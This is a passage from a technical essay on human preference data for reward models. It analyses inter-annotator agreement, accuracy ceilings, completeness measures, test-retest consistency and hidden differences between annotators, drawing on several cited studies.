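The accuracies for Jin and colleagues belong to six general-purpose language models that acted as judges, each averaged over the three students.

The agreement rates are hard to compare because the rules for ties differ. Suppose that two annotators both see no difference between the responses in 20 of 100 comparisons, and that they agree on 80 percent of the other 80. With the same opinions, their agreement rate is 84 percent if they may declare ties and a shared tie counts as agreement, 80 percent if ties are dropped, and 74 percent on average if they must choose a response and do so at random in the 20 ties.

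Removing contested comparisons has a larger effect. Suppose everyone agrees on a quarter of comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest, so that two annotators agree 62.5 percent of the time. A developer collects three votes on each comparison and keeps only the unanimous ones. Two new annotators would agree on 78.6 percent of the remaining comparisons, while the three original votes would show 100 percent agreement. The agreement figure for HelpSteer3-Preference does not belong in the table because it excludes the most contested comparisons.

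### From agreement to a ceiling

Take one comparison with vote share $p$ and draw two annotators at random. They both pick the first response with probability $p^2$ and both pick the second with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A predictor given $p$ but not the annotator's identity is most accurate if it always chooses the more popular response. It then matches an annotator's vote with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. At $p = 0.75$, the predictor is right 75 percent of the time, while two annotators agree 62.5 percent of the time. The predictor does better because it never chooses the minority response, whereas a randomly chosen annotator does so a quarter of the time.

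To average over a dataset, let $d = |2p-1|$ be the winning margin, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Average agreement $a$ and the accuracy ceiling $C$ are then

$$a = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}.$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, and so $C$ is at least $a$. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d^2]} = \sqrt{2a-1}$. Together these give

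$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The accuracy ceiling equals the agreement rate only if every comparison is either unanimous or an even split. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest if every comparison has the same margin.

When annotators agree 62.5 percent of the time, the accuracy ceiling can be as low as 62.5 percent or as high as 75 percent. It is 62.5 percent if a quarter of comparisons are unanimous and the rest split evenly, and 75 percent if every comparison splits 75–25. A reward model with 62.5 percent accuracy has nothing left to learn from the text in the first case, but could avoid a third of its errors in the second. A model that matches human agreement may therefore still be below the ceiling.

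The range of possible accuracy ceilings is widest when agreement is 62.5 percent, which is close to many of the published rates. The ceiling can be as high as 72.4 percent when agreement is 60 percent, 81.6 percent when it is 70 percent, and 88.7 percent when it is 80 percent.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4 percent human agreement as a "practical upper bound" on accuracy. Its model reached 65.7 percent, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous comparisons. But if the test uses one expert's vote per comparison, the ceiling is between 71.4 and 82.7 percent, so between 6 and 17 of the model's 34 errors per 100 predictions were avoidable in principle. Too little data could explain some of these errors, but the agreement rate does not rule out a limit in the model.

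The bounds assume that both votes come from the same population, that neither annotator influences the other, and that the developer measures agreement and accuracy on the same kind of comparison. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, chose among their reward models using only votes that labelers had cast with high confidence, so accuracy on that set would not be comparable with agreement on all votes. The 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers in Anthropic's data can't go into the formula either, because the two groups may have different vote shares. But a researcher's vote can serve as a prediction of a crowdworker's vote, so the accuracy ceiling for crowdworkers must be at least about 63 percent on those comparisons, and it could be far higher.

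The ceiling also applies only to predictors without information about who is voting. A model given each voter's tastes may exceed it, as in the earlier example of long and short answers.

### Models that predict people better than other people do

A reward model can exceed human agreement because it learns from many people's votes, and their individual errors partly cancel out. The label-flipping experiments by Shen and colleagues show how much noise this averaging can absorb. They trained four language models as reward models on each of four datasets, then repeated the training with 30 percent of the labels flipped. In 14 of the 16 cases, the reward model kept at least 88 percent of its best accuracy. Flipping 30 percent of the *test* votes would be much worse, because it would lower the highest accuracy a model can reach rather than just make it harder to reach. Even a perfect predictor's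 accuracy would fall from, say, 75 percent to 60.

Stiennon and colleagues compared how well a single labeler's vote could be predicted by another labeler, by their larger reward model, and by a panel of at least three other labelers. The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard errors.

| Source of the summaries | Another labeler | Reward model | Panel of labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model, Reddit | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
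| Larger supervised model, Reddit | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 73.1 ± 2.9% |
| Model trained with RLHF, Reddit | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 62.3 ± 2.1% | 66.0 ± 7.6% |
| Larger supervised model, news | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |

In every row, the reward model is close to human agreement, but the panel did better, so closeness to human agreement doesn't show that only noise remained. The panel had no information about the person whose vote it was predicting, so the ceiling is at least as high as the panel's accuracy, apart from sampling error. In the first row, the ceiling is probably between 74.4 and 80.5 percent, and the reward model fell short of it. The differences in the other rows are within the margin of error.

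On the comparisons in the first row that researchers also judged, a researcher agreed with a labeler 77.7 percent of the time, a higher rate than the panel's. Researchers judged only some of the comparisons, though, and these may have been easier. Accuracy was also still rising by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data and 1.8 with each doubling of model size, which suggests room for improvement.

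The results from Jin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Two of their three students agreed with each other on 78.4 percent of pairs, on average. All six language-model judges agreed with the students more often than that, and the best, DeepSeek V2.5, averaged 84.1 percent. One student agreed with DeepSeek on 90.3 percent of pairs but with the other two students on only about 79 percent. Three students are too few to tell us much about people in general, but for these three, the accuracy ceiling was clearly higher than their agreement with each other.

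There is no agreement rate for Arena's users, but the two models in *DualEval* provide some information about the accuracy ceiling. Given the same text for all 891 pairs, Arena's model was right about 75 percent of the time and the public model about 62 percent. Within sampling error, at least 13 of the public model's 38 errors per 100 predictions were therefore avoidable. A developer who had only the public model could easily have attributed those errors to noise. The comparison does not show why the public model made them. Arena's model is larger, and it may also have learned from people more like those whose votes were in the test. The 25 errors per 100 that Arena's model made could be noise, or they could also be avoidable.

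### What further votes add

A better predictor can only raise the lower limit on the ceiling. Lowering the upper limit requires more votes on the same comparisons, because the range is wide only because we don't know how much the winning margin varies. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the data of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers voted 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and 22 to 0 on another. Margins that differ this much rule out the highest ceiling the formula allows, though two examples don't show how common such cases are.

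A third vote does not help distinguish datasets with the same agreement. Three annotators are unanimous with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, which averages $(3a-1)/2$ across comparisons and so depends only on the agreement $a$. For the experts who compared research reports, agreement of 71.4 percent implies that 57.1 percent of comparisons should be unanimous, and 57.8 percent were. With four or more votes, the share of unanimous comparisons can differ between datasets with the same agreement. The table gives this share for the two extreme cases with 62.5 percent agreement.

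| Votes per comparison | Every comparison splits 75–25 | A quarter unanimous, the rest coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| 6 | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 25.1% |

With four votes, the share of comparisons that split 2–2 is more informative, at 21.1 percent in the first case and 28.1 percent in the second. This share, $s$, reveals the average fourth power of the margin:

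$$s = \tfrac38\big(1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] + \mathbb{E}[d^4]\big).$$

Knowing both averages gives a tighter lower limit on the average margin,

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[d^2]^{3/2}}{\mathbb{E}[d^4]^{1/2}},$$

and a tighter upper limit by a similar argument. Suppose that agreement is 62.5 percent and 24.4 percent of comparisons split 2–2. The ceiling must then lie between 66.1 and 72.5 percent, where two votes alone would have allowed anything from 62.5 to 75. Each further pair of votes narrows the range again.

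These calculations treat the rates as known exactly. With a few hundred comparisons, sampling error in $s$ could easily span much of the seven-point difference between the two extremes. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to collect ten votes on each of several hundred randomly chosen comparisons than one extra vote on each of thousands. The sample has to be random because the contested comparisons determine the answer.

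### Majority votes change the ceiling

Some developers combine several votes into a majority label and test against that. A majority is easier to predict than one person's vote. If the more popular response has a vote share of $m$, it wins a majority of three votes with probability

$$3m^2 - 2m^3.$$

At $m = 0.75$, the ceiling is 84.4 percent for labels set by a majority of three votes and 89.6 percent for a majority of five. A reward model with 75 percent accuracy on such comparisons would therefore reach the ceiling when tested against single votes, but fall well short of it when tested against majorities. Majority voting doesn't raise the ceiling when the votes are coin tosses, because the majority is then a coin toss too. In the example where a quarter of comparisons are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling stays at 62.5 percent however many votes go into each label.

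Majority labels thus make it easier to see what a model has missed, as long as the developer compares its accuracy with the right ceiling. If each test label for the research reports were the majority vote of the three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92 percent, and the model's 65.7 percent would look much worse.

For pairs of street images, *UrbanAlign* (2026) randomly splits the people who voted into two groups and measures how often the groups' majorities agree. Over six questions, such as which place looks livelier, the majorities agree 83.5 percent of the time on average, while the model averages 72.4 percent. On which place looks safer, the model scored 81.8 percent and the majorities agreed 81.6 percent of the time, which *UrbanAlign* takes as a sign that the category is "fully solved". But agreement between two majorities has the same limitation as agreement between two people.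 By the formula above, 81.6 percent agreement means that the best possible predictor of one group's majority could be right up to 89.7 percent of the time.

The calculation can also put the ceiling too high. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters for each pair, estimates the ceiling as the average share of votes on the winning side. It reports 74.1 percent and describes this as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four. However, the formula includes the rater's own vote when it determines the majority. In a 3–2 split, a rater on the side of three faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and a rater on the side of two faces a 3–1 majority for the other design. If a tie counts as half right, the average accuracy for such a pair is 30 percent, but the formula gives 60 percent. The same formula would give an average of 68.8 percent for raters who tossed a coin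 on every pair.

*TASTE* also warns that accuracy above 78 percent probably means that test data leaked into training. That limit is too strict for a test against majority votes. If every pair had a true split of 69–31, the formula would give about 74.1 percent, but a perfect predictor would match the majority of five raters about 82 percent of the time.

Averages over a whole dataset are even more stable and tell us even less about single votes. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer and kept ties as a third label. They estimated the popularity of four positions from each of two random halves of the data, and the results matched with a reliability of about 0.97. They note that this does not set an upper limit on how well a model could predict individual answers. People may disagree about nearly every pair while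 the average ranking of the four positions hardly changes.

### Completeness

Once there is an estimate of the ceiling, accuracy can be expressed as a share of what was achievable. Fudenberg and colleagues call this share completeness. They define it through prediction error, as the reduction in error that a model achieves relative to a naive rule, divided by the largest reduction possible with the same inputs. In terms of accuracy,

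$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

When two responses are compared in random order, guessing gives a baseline accuracy of 50 percent. A reward model with 70 percent accuracy then has a completeness of 0.8 if the ceiling is 75 percent and 1.0 if the ceiling is 70 percent, so uncertainty about the ceiling makes completeness uncertain too. If the InstructGPT labelers' agreement of 72.6 percent holds for the votes used in the test, the reward model's completeness was anywhere from 0.67 to 0.99. For the model that compared research reports, the range is 0.48 to 0.73, assuming single votes. Completeness is meant to help decide whether to look for a better model or for new inputs, but both ranges are too wide to settle that.

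Fudenberg and colleagues had many answers to each question, so they could be more precise. Completeness in their three applications ranged from 24 percent, for a model of how people try to produce random sequences, to the 95 percent for lotteries described earlier. When nearly every input is unique, as with prompts and responses, they suggest assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. For text, the result would depend on which responses count as similar. A more powerful learning algorithm is another possible benchmark, but its accuracy is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

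Completeness also depends on which comparisons are in the test. Suppose a reward model is right on 60 percent of subtle comparisons, where the ceiling is 75 percent, so its completeness is 0.4. Now add an equal number of obvious comparisons, on which both the model and the best possible predictor are always right. Accuracy rises to 80 percent and the ceiling to 87.5 percent, so completeness doubles to 0.8 without any change in the model. A developer who cares about subtle differences between good responses should calculate completeness separately on those comparisons.

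Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends only on which response the model favours, not how strongly. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, proposes measuring completeness by how much a model shortens the description of the data, which amounts to using the log loss from the first section. The best possible score then depends on the entropy of the votes. If every comparison splits 75–25 and a reward model always gives the more popular response a probability of 55 percent, its accuracy is 75 percent, and its completeness is 1.0 by accuracy but only 0.35 by log loss. This matters for RLHF because the third step uses the size of each score gap as well as its direction.

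## Do people repeat their own votes, and what does that reveal?

In the earlier example of long and short answers, inter-annotator agreement was 50 percent both for readers with fixed tastes and for annotators who toss coins. Test–retest agreement, which is how often an annotator who sees a comparison again gives the same vote, can distinguish the two cases. It is 82 percent for each reader and 50 percent for each coin-tosser.

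### Three populations behind an even split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly what anonymous votes on a single comparison cannot determine. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which includes values, habits, understanding of the instructions and any other lasting trait. Each time annotators look at the comparison, they privately prefer the first response (+1), the second (−1) or neither (0). The 0 covers ties, refusals and a sense that the two can't be compared. An annotator's type determines the probability of each outcome but not the outcome itself. If the interface requires a choice, an annotator at 0 picks either response with equal probability.

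Three quantities describe the population:

- The average preference $\mu$ is the mean of the votes when they count as +1 and −1. The vote share is $(1+\mu)/2$.
- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, across annotators, of each person's own average vote. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same tendencies, to 1, when two equal camps never waver.
- The non-binary share $\alpha$ is how often annotators privately prefer neither response.

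An even split of votes fits at least three very different populations.

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier vote | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random each time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm views | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

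The right response differs in each case. A developer might average out the random leanings, train separate models for the two camps, and drop or rewrite comparisons where nobody has a preference.

### What a vote share leaves open

The main theorem covers any split, even or not. The vote share fixes $\mu$, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ and $\tau$ can then take any non-negative values that satisfy

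$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu^2 + \alpha + \tau \le 1.$$

If 70 percent of votes go to the first response, $\mu$ is 0.4, but this split could arise in several ways. If every annotator picks that response 70 percent of the time, $\tau$ is zero. If 70 percent of annotators always pick it and 30 percent never do, $\tau$ is 0.84. If 40 percent always pick it and the other 60 percent have no preference, half of the votes from that second group also go to it by chance, adding the remaining 30 percentage points. In that case, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.24.

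Someone who has no preference on a fraction $a$ of occasions can have an average vote of at most $1-a$ in either direction, and averaging this bound over the population gives the limit on $\alpha$. The limit on $\tau$ follows because squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size. Mixing a population of identical annotators with one whose members are each completely firm or completely indifferent can produce every permitted combination.

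Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help. Any test that uses anonymous either-or votes to distinguish two populations with the same vote share will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, because its error rates in the two populations add up to at least 100 percent.

The theorem doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for choices. It does assume that undecided annotators are equally likely to pick either response, which is optimistic. Suppose 40 percent of annotators have no preference and, because they must choose, pick the longer response 80 percent of the time. If everyone else splits evenly, the longer response gets 62 percent of the votes. Saravanan and colleagues show that when undecided annotators favor one response, even the direction of the real preferences becomes uncertain.

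### Hidden groups in a whole dataset

The theorem treats each comparison separately. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that looking across thousands of comparisons also fails to identify the camps if each person casts one vote and nobody records who cast it. This is true even though people who like long answers in one comparison presumably like them in others.

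They assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\beta$ that vary from person to person, and that each person votes by the Bradley–Terry formula. Let half the population have weights $\beta$ and the other half exactly the opposite, $-\beta$. If two responses differ in their features by $\Delta$, the vote share is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top\Delta) = \tfrac12,$$

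because $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$ always add up to 1. Every comparison splits evenly, however strong the tastes. A population that cares about nothing would produce identical data.

The problem remains when the camps are uneven. With 80 percent of annotators at $\beta$ and 20 percent at $-\beta$, the vote share is $0.2 + 0.6\,\sigma(\beta^\top\Delta)$. A population with 60 percent at $\beta$ and 40 percent indifferent has the same vote share on every comparison, so a dissenting 20 percent can be mistaken for 40 percent who don't care.

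Anonymous votes can also hide which response has the higher average score across people, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out. If 70 percent of people prefer the first response by a score gap of 1 and 30 percent prefer the second by a gap of 4, the first gets 52 percent of the votes, but the second's average score is 0.5 higher.

One solution is to ask people to pick the best of three responses. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, evenly spaced in length, and people fall into two equal camps. One camp's scores rise by 2 with each step up in length, and the other's fall by 2. Every pair still splits 50–50, but when people choose among all three, only 12 percent pick the medium answer, compared with 33 percent if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices can reveal the whole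 distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, that people's tastes are unrelated to which responses they see, and that extreme tastes are not too common.

These results apply to unlimited data, and the gain in the simulation was modest. The simulation used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made one choice. The algorithm sorted users into probable groups and trained a language model for each group. On the two opposed personalities, its accuracy was 51.5 and 55.0 percent when users chose between two options, and 58.4 percent on both when they chose among three. Models trained on a large dataset with the true group labels reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent. For the third personality, two options did slightly better than three.

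The other option is to collect many votes from each person and record who cast each one. If the features are known, enough varied comparisons determine how much weight that person gives each feature. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a language reward model has a great many. Repeating a comparison requires much less data, because the aim is only to find out whether people differ in stable ways, not how they differ.

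### Subtracting people's disagreement with themselves

Let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator $i$ picks the first response on any one occasion, and let $p$ be the average over annotators, which is the vote share. Two different annotators disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{between}} = 2p(1-p) = 2p - 2p^2.$$

One annotator who votes twice, independently, disagrees with the earlier vote with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaged over annotators, this is

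$$D_{\text{within}} = 2p - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i^2].$$

Subtracting leaves $2(\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - p^2)$, which is twice the variance of $p_i$. Since $\tau$ uses votes of +1 and −1, it equals four times that variance, and so

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose different annotators disagree 35 percent of the time, and annotators who vote again disagree with their own earlier vote 20 percent of the time. The difference is 0.15, so $\tau$ is 0.30. The 35 percent figure alone would allow any $\tau$ from 0 to 0.70. Stable differences between people account for 15 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, and people's inconsistency with their own earlier votes accounts for the other 20.

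The formula is linear in the two disagreement rates, so it also holds for averages over a dataset, as long as both rates come from the same comparisons and the same population of annotators. Combining rates from different studies can give impossible results. If self-disagreement were 32 percent in one study and disagreement between people 28 percent in another, $\tau$ would be −0.08, but $\tau$ is a variance and can't be negative.

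If the 35 percent disagreement between annotators and the 20 percent self-disagreement are averages over a dataset, we can also use them to estimate how much more accurate a reward model could be if it were given each annotator's identity. By the formula in the previous section, 65 percent agreement between annotators puts the accuracy ceiling for a text-only model between 65 and 77.4 percent. The same argument works for one person's repeated votes, with $p_i$ in place of $p$. Self-agreement of 80 percent puts the ceiling between 80 and 88.7 percent for a model that is also given each annotator's leanings on each comparison. Using identity would therefore raise the ceiling by at least 2.6 points, and probably by more. A real model would still have to learn those leanings from other votes by the same people.

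### What an abstain option adds

Repeated votes separate the two firm camps from the other populations in the table, but they can't separate random leanings from an absence of preferences, because in both cases people contradict their own earlier votes half the time. An abstain button does separate those two, because its use reveals $\alpha$ directly. But the button alone can't separate random leanings from firm camps, since neither population would use it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstentions together determine $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$, and that neither is enough alone.

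They also simulated a developer who has to choose between averaging votes, personalising the model and asking for more information. The situations calling for each choice had matching vote shares, so ordinary votes distinguished them at a rate near chance. Repeats identified when to personalise, abstentions identified when to ask for more information, and only the combination reliably identified all three situations. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the result checks the algebra but provides little evidence about how people behave.

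A single "abstain" button is ambiguous, because people may press it when the responses are equally good, when they refuse to judge, or when one response is kinder and the other more accurate. Separate buttons would distinguish these reasons. Offering the option both times people are asked to judge would also show whether some people habitually abstain, and whether their preferences differ from other people's when they do vote.

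### How many repeats are enough?

Saravanan and colleagues derive sample sizes for a rule that sorts comparisons by whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ exceed chosen thresholds. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, $Q$ the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of sorting any of them wrongly. It is enough to collect, for each comparison,

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{single}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{abstain}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},$$

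where $n_{\text{repeat}}$ counts people who vote twice, $n_{\text{single}}$ counts ordinary votes and $n_{\text{abstain}}$ counts responses collected with an abstain button. With a distance of 0.15 and a 5 percent chance of error, the numbers are as follows.

| Comparisons to sort | People voting twice, per comparison | Ordinary votes, per comparison | Votes with an abstain button, per comparison |
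|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,809 | 27,236 | 426 |
| 1,000 | 16,633 | 66,533 | 1,040 |

Sample sizes like 27,000 votes on one pair of chatbot answers are guaranteed to be enough for any population the model allows, but much smaller samples often work. The simulation used 512 ordinary votes per comparison, plus at most 64 repeat votes and at most 64 votes with an abstain button. Even that is far more than the one to five votes per comparison in typical datasets, so sorting individual comparisons this way is rarely practical.

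Estimating the average $\tau$ over the whole dataset takes far fewer votes. One way is to collect one repeated vote and one pair of votes from different people for each of 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons. If the true rates are 20 and 35 percent and the votes come from many annotators, the standard error of $\tau$ is about 0.04. That is small enough to distinguish 0.30 from zero, but the average can't show whether every comparison has a $\tau$ of 0.30 or a third of them have 0.90 and the rest have zero.

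Estimating $\mu$ from the votes and squaring it also gives an estimate of $\tau$ that is too low on average by $(1-\mu^2)/n_{\text{single}}$. With three votes per comparison and the rates above, the shortfall is 0.23, most of the 0.30 that the developer is looking for. Counting disagreements between pairs of different annotators avoids this bias. This is equivalent to a corrected estimate that Saravanan and colleagues offer as an option, though they use the simpler, biased one for their main results.

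### How often people repeat themselves

There is little direct evidence on whether people repeat their votes on chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair used stored information about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0 percent.

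| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, and more if some participants are more consistent than others. The scale also had a midpoint, "about the same". Choosing it the second time would count as a failure to repeat, so some of the 24 failures may not be reversals.

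These numbers can't be used in the between-minus-within formula, because each participant judged responses written for them and nobody else voted on the same pairs. They do help in judging the study's reward model. Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested the model only on strong ones, where it correctly predicted 72.8 percent of votes. People repeated such votes at almost the same rate, 73.9 percent, but the model could still have had room to improve. With that level of self-agreement, a predictor that knows the person could be right up to about 85 percent of the time, assuming that the two sessions are comparable.

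In the ICML position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Few datasets show annotators the same item twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs, so a few people with many consistent pairs probably lowered the pooled rate considerably.

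Among the inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and response. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 to be "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding an opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct from whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, a neutral answer about a celebrity may seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. The 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed, so they can't show how common such inconsistency is.

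The PluriHarms analysis covers 100 annotators and seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. An annotator's ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

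Inconsistency between paraphrases is weaker evidence of noise than inconsistency on identical items. The reworded reactor request asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound more like engineering than sabotage. If many people react to that wording the same way, a reward model could learn to predict their reaction. That reaction would then not be noise by the definition used here, even if the developer would rather the wording made no difference.

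In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Random flips that affect everyone equally would not produce this pattern. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

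### People who defend a choice they did not make

In psychology, choice blindness is the failure to notice that an experimenter has swapped one's choice for the alternative. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in 50 people recruited online, each of whom compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed the participant's chosen response and asked for a reason, except that on four of the 20 it showed the other response.

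Participants pointed out the swap in 9 percent of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never did. Some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they remembered it without noticing the change. During the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swap, so the 9 percent figure probably understates how often they noticed something.

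The experiment suggests that people's explanations are poor evidence that their votes were firm. A developer who asks annotators to justify their votes may receive fluent reasons for votes they would not repeat. However, the experiment does not measure test–retest agreement, because participants voted only once, and someone who overlooks a swap might still make the original choice if asked again.

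Wu then tested how unstable labels affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of about 160,000 training pairs, leaving the test votes unchanged. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, the smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and with 30 percent its accuracy was still above 61 percent. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses was much more sensitive. For the smaller model it fell by half with 16 percent of labels swapped, and for the larger with 33 percent. This fits the earlier account that random flips shrink leads without reversing them.

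The damage was worse when the swaps were concentrated on close comparisons. After swapping the 30 percent of training pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps changed the ranking of only 23 percent. If the preferences people fail to repeat are mostly slight ones, as the three-day study hints, then real reversals are also concentrated on close comparisons. But the experiment is harsher than ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while an undecided annotator voting at random would reverse only about half.

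In practice, the test votes would be unstable too, so low accuracy alone would not show whether the problem was in the votes or the model. Repeated votes would provide separate evidence.

### What can pass for a firm preference

The between-minus-within formula assumes that a person's two votes are independent given their stable type. Several ordinary features of annotation violate this, and most of them make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

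Most obviously, an annotator who remembers an earlier vote may repeat it to appear consistent or to save effort. In the earlier example, annotators disagreed with each other 35 percent of the time and with their own earlier votes 20 percent of the time. Suppose there are no stable differences between annotators, so the true rate within annotators is also 35 percent. If people copy their earlier vote from memory on 43 percent of repeats, the observed rate drops to 20 percent. The formula then gives the same $\tau$ of 0.30, even though there are no stable differences.

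It is unclear how much this matters for chatbot responses. Participants in Wu's experiment seldom objected when, moments after choosing, they were shown the wrong response as their choice, which suggests that explicit memory of such choices is weak. But some of their explanations drew on the response they had originally chosen, so memory without awareness may be enough to influence a second vote. Wu also cites earlier work in which people chose between faces, were given the one they had rejected, and then tended to favor it in later choices. Asking annotators to explain a vote before repeating it could therefore create some of the consistency that the repeat is supposed to measure.

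A longer gap between votes reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds, which makes stable differences look smaller. The three-day study used only one gap, so it can't show how these effects balance.

An annotator's mood can also look like a lasting preference. A tired annotator may prefer short answers all afternoon and long ones the next morning. A repeat in the same session would make the afternoon's preference look persistent, so what counts as persistent depends on the time between votes. Repeating comparisons both within a session and days later would help separate moods from lasting differences. Suppose people contradict themselves 10 percent of the time within a session and 20 percent after three days, while different people disagree 35 percent of the time. If memory plays no part, 10 of the 35 points come from momentary variation, 10 from states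 that outlast a session but not three days, and 15 from differences that last longer. But annotators remember their earlier votes best within a session, which would make some of the momentary variation look like mood.

The position of the responses can produce an even larger error. Suppose annotators always pick the response on the left without reading either, and the interface draws a random order for each annotator and keeps it for the repeat. Different annotators then disagree 50 percent of the time, no one disagrees with their own earlier vote, and $\tau$ is 1, the value for two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Drawing a new order for each repeat raises self-disagreement to 50 percent and lowers $\tau$ to 0. But the votes still aren't noise, because anyone who recorded the order could predict all of them. Low self-agreement shows only that the variation doesn't come from a lasting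 trait. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore treat consistency across presentation orders and consistency over time as separate checks.

Repeated votes can't reveal that someone consistently misreads the instructions, even if the repeats are spaced out or the answers reordered. Suppose that 80 percent of annotators always choose an accurate answer over a longer one, and 20 percent always choose the longer one because they think "helpful" means "detailed". Two randomly chosen annotators disagree 32 percent of the time, everyone repeats their own votes, and $\tau$ is 0.64. The figures would be the same if the 20 percent understood the instructions but valued detail more. Clearer instructions would fix the misreading, while a real difference in values might justify a personalised model. Saravanan and colleagues state that $\tau$ can reflect either. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing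 annotators about how they interpret the criteria and testing statistically whether an item means the same thing to different groups.

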